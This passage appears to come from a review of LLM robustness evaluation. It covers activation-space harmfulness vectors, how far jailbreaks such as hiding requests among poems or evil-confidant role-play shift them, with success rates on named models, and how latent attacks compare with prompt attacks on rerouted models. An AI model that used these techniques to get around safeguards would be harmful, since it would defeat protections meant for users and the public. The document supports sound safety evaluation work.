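Ball and colleagues then asked whether jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless to the model. They computed a harmfulness vector as the difference in mean activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites, much like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced how closely the activations at the end of the instruction aligned with this vector. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B.

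But jailbreaks that reduced the alignment more were not always more successful. Hiding the harmful request among poems was one of the jailbreaks that reduced it most, yet this worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play as an evil confidant reduced it comparatively little but worked on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B. Ball and colleagues therefore suggest that jailbreaks may succeed in more than one way.

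They measured the reduction only in jailbreaks that had worked. Failed attempts might show an equally large reduction, in which case the reduction would not explain why some jailbreaks succeed. Comparing successful and failed attempts that use the same template would be a better test.

A model might also detect that a request is harmful but comply because its training to follow instructions has a stronger effect. This would fit with the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues reported. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vector from the end of the instruction, where harmfulness and refusal may be mixed together. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the reduction was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

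These differences limit what an evaluator can learn from testing one direction. A model could resist directional ablation and still comply with a role-play prompt that barely affects that direction. A gradient search over activations is less restricted, so it could in principle find the shift that the role-play causes, but only if its size limit allows a shift that large. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can also use feedback from activations to guide a search for jailbreak prompts.

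### Four possible results

A model may withstand both latent perturbations and jailbreak prompts, only one of them, or neither. Ordinary chat models often fail both tests, as Mistral 7B did before rerouting. For such models, the latent test is useful mainly because it is quick. A developer can learn within minutes that the model needs more work, and there is little point in running days of prompt attacks until it has improved.

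Some models resist latent attacks but fail against a jailbreak prompt. In Che and colleagues' comparison, this happened in a relative sense whenever a prompt recovered more knowledge than the latent attack did. It usually means the latent test was too weak, because a complete search over embeddings, with enough positions and no limit on perturbation size, would do at least as well as any prompt. The evaluator should treat the model as vulnerable, whatever its latent score, and repeat the latent test with looser limits or a better search.

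No useful model has been convincingly shown to withstand every attack. TAR came closest in Che and colleagues' benchmark, where the best of 11 attacks raised its exam score only from 28% to 36%. But its MT-Bench score was 0.12, which means it could barely write. Other models have withstood prompts and small latent perturbations, then failed when researchers removed the size limit. When a model passes both the prompt and latent tests, evaluators should check that it can still write normally, that the same attacks succeed on an undefended model, and that the attacks get stronger as the limits are relaxed. If so, the latent result is a reason to expect some resistance to new prompts, but only to those that shift activations no more than the test did.

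The rerouted models are the clearest examples of models that withstand most prompts but not latent attacks. If the weights are open, this vulnerability is simply a failure. If the model is closed, it could mean that no prompt produces the harmful states, or that the evaluator hasn't yet found one that does. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because human testers eventually jailbroke the rerouted Llama 3 through conversation after most automated single prompts had failed. The evaluator should try other kinds of prompt, especially long conversations, before dismissing the latent failure. If those fail too, the report to the developer should give separate success rates for prompts and latent attacks.
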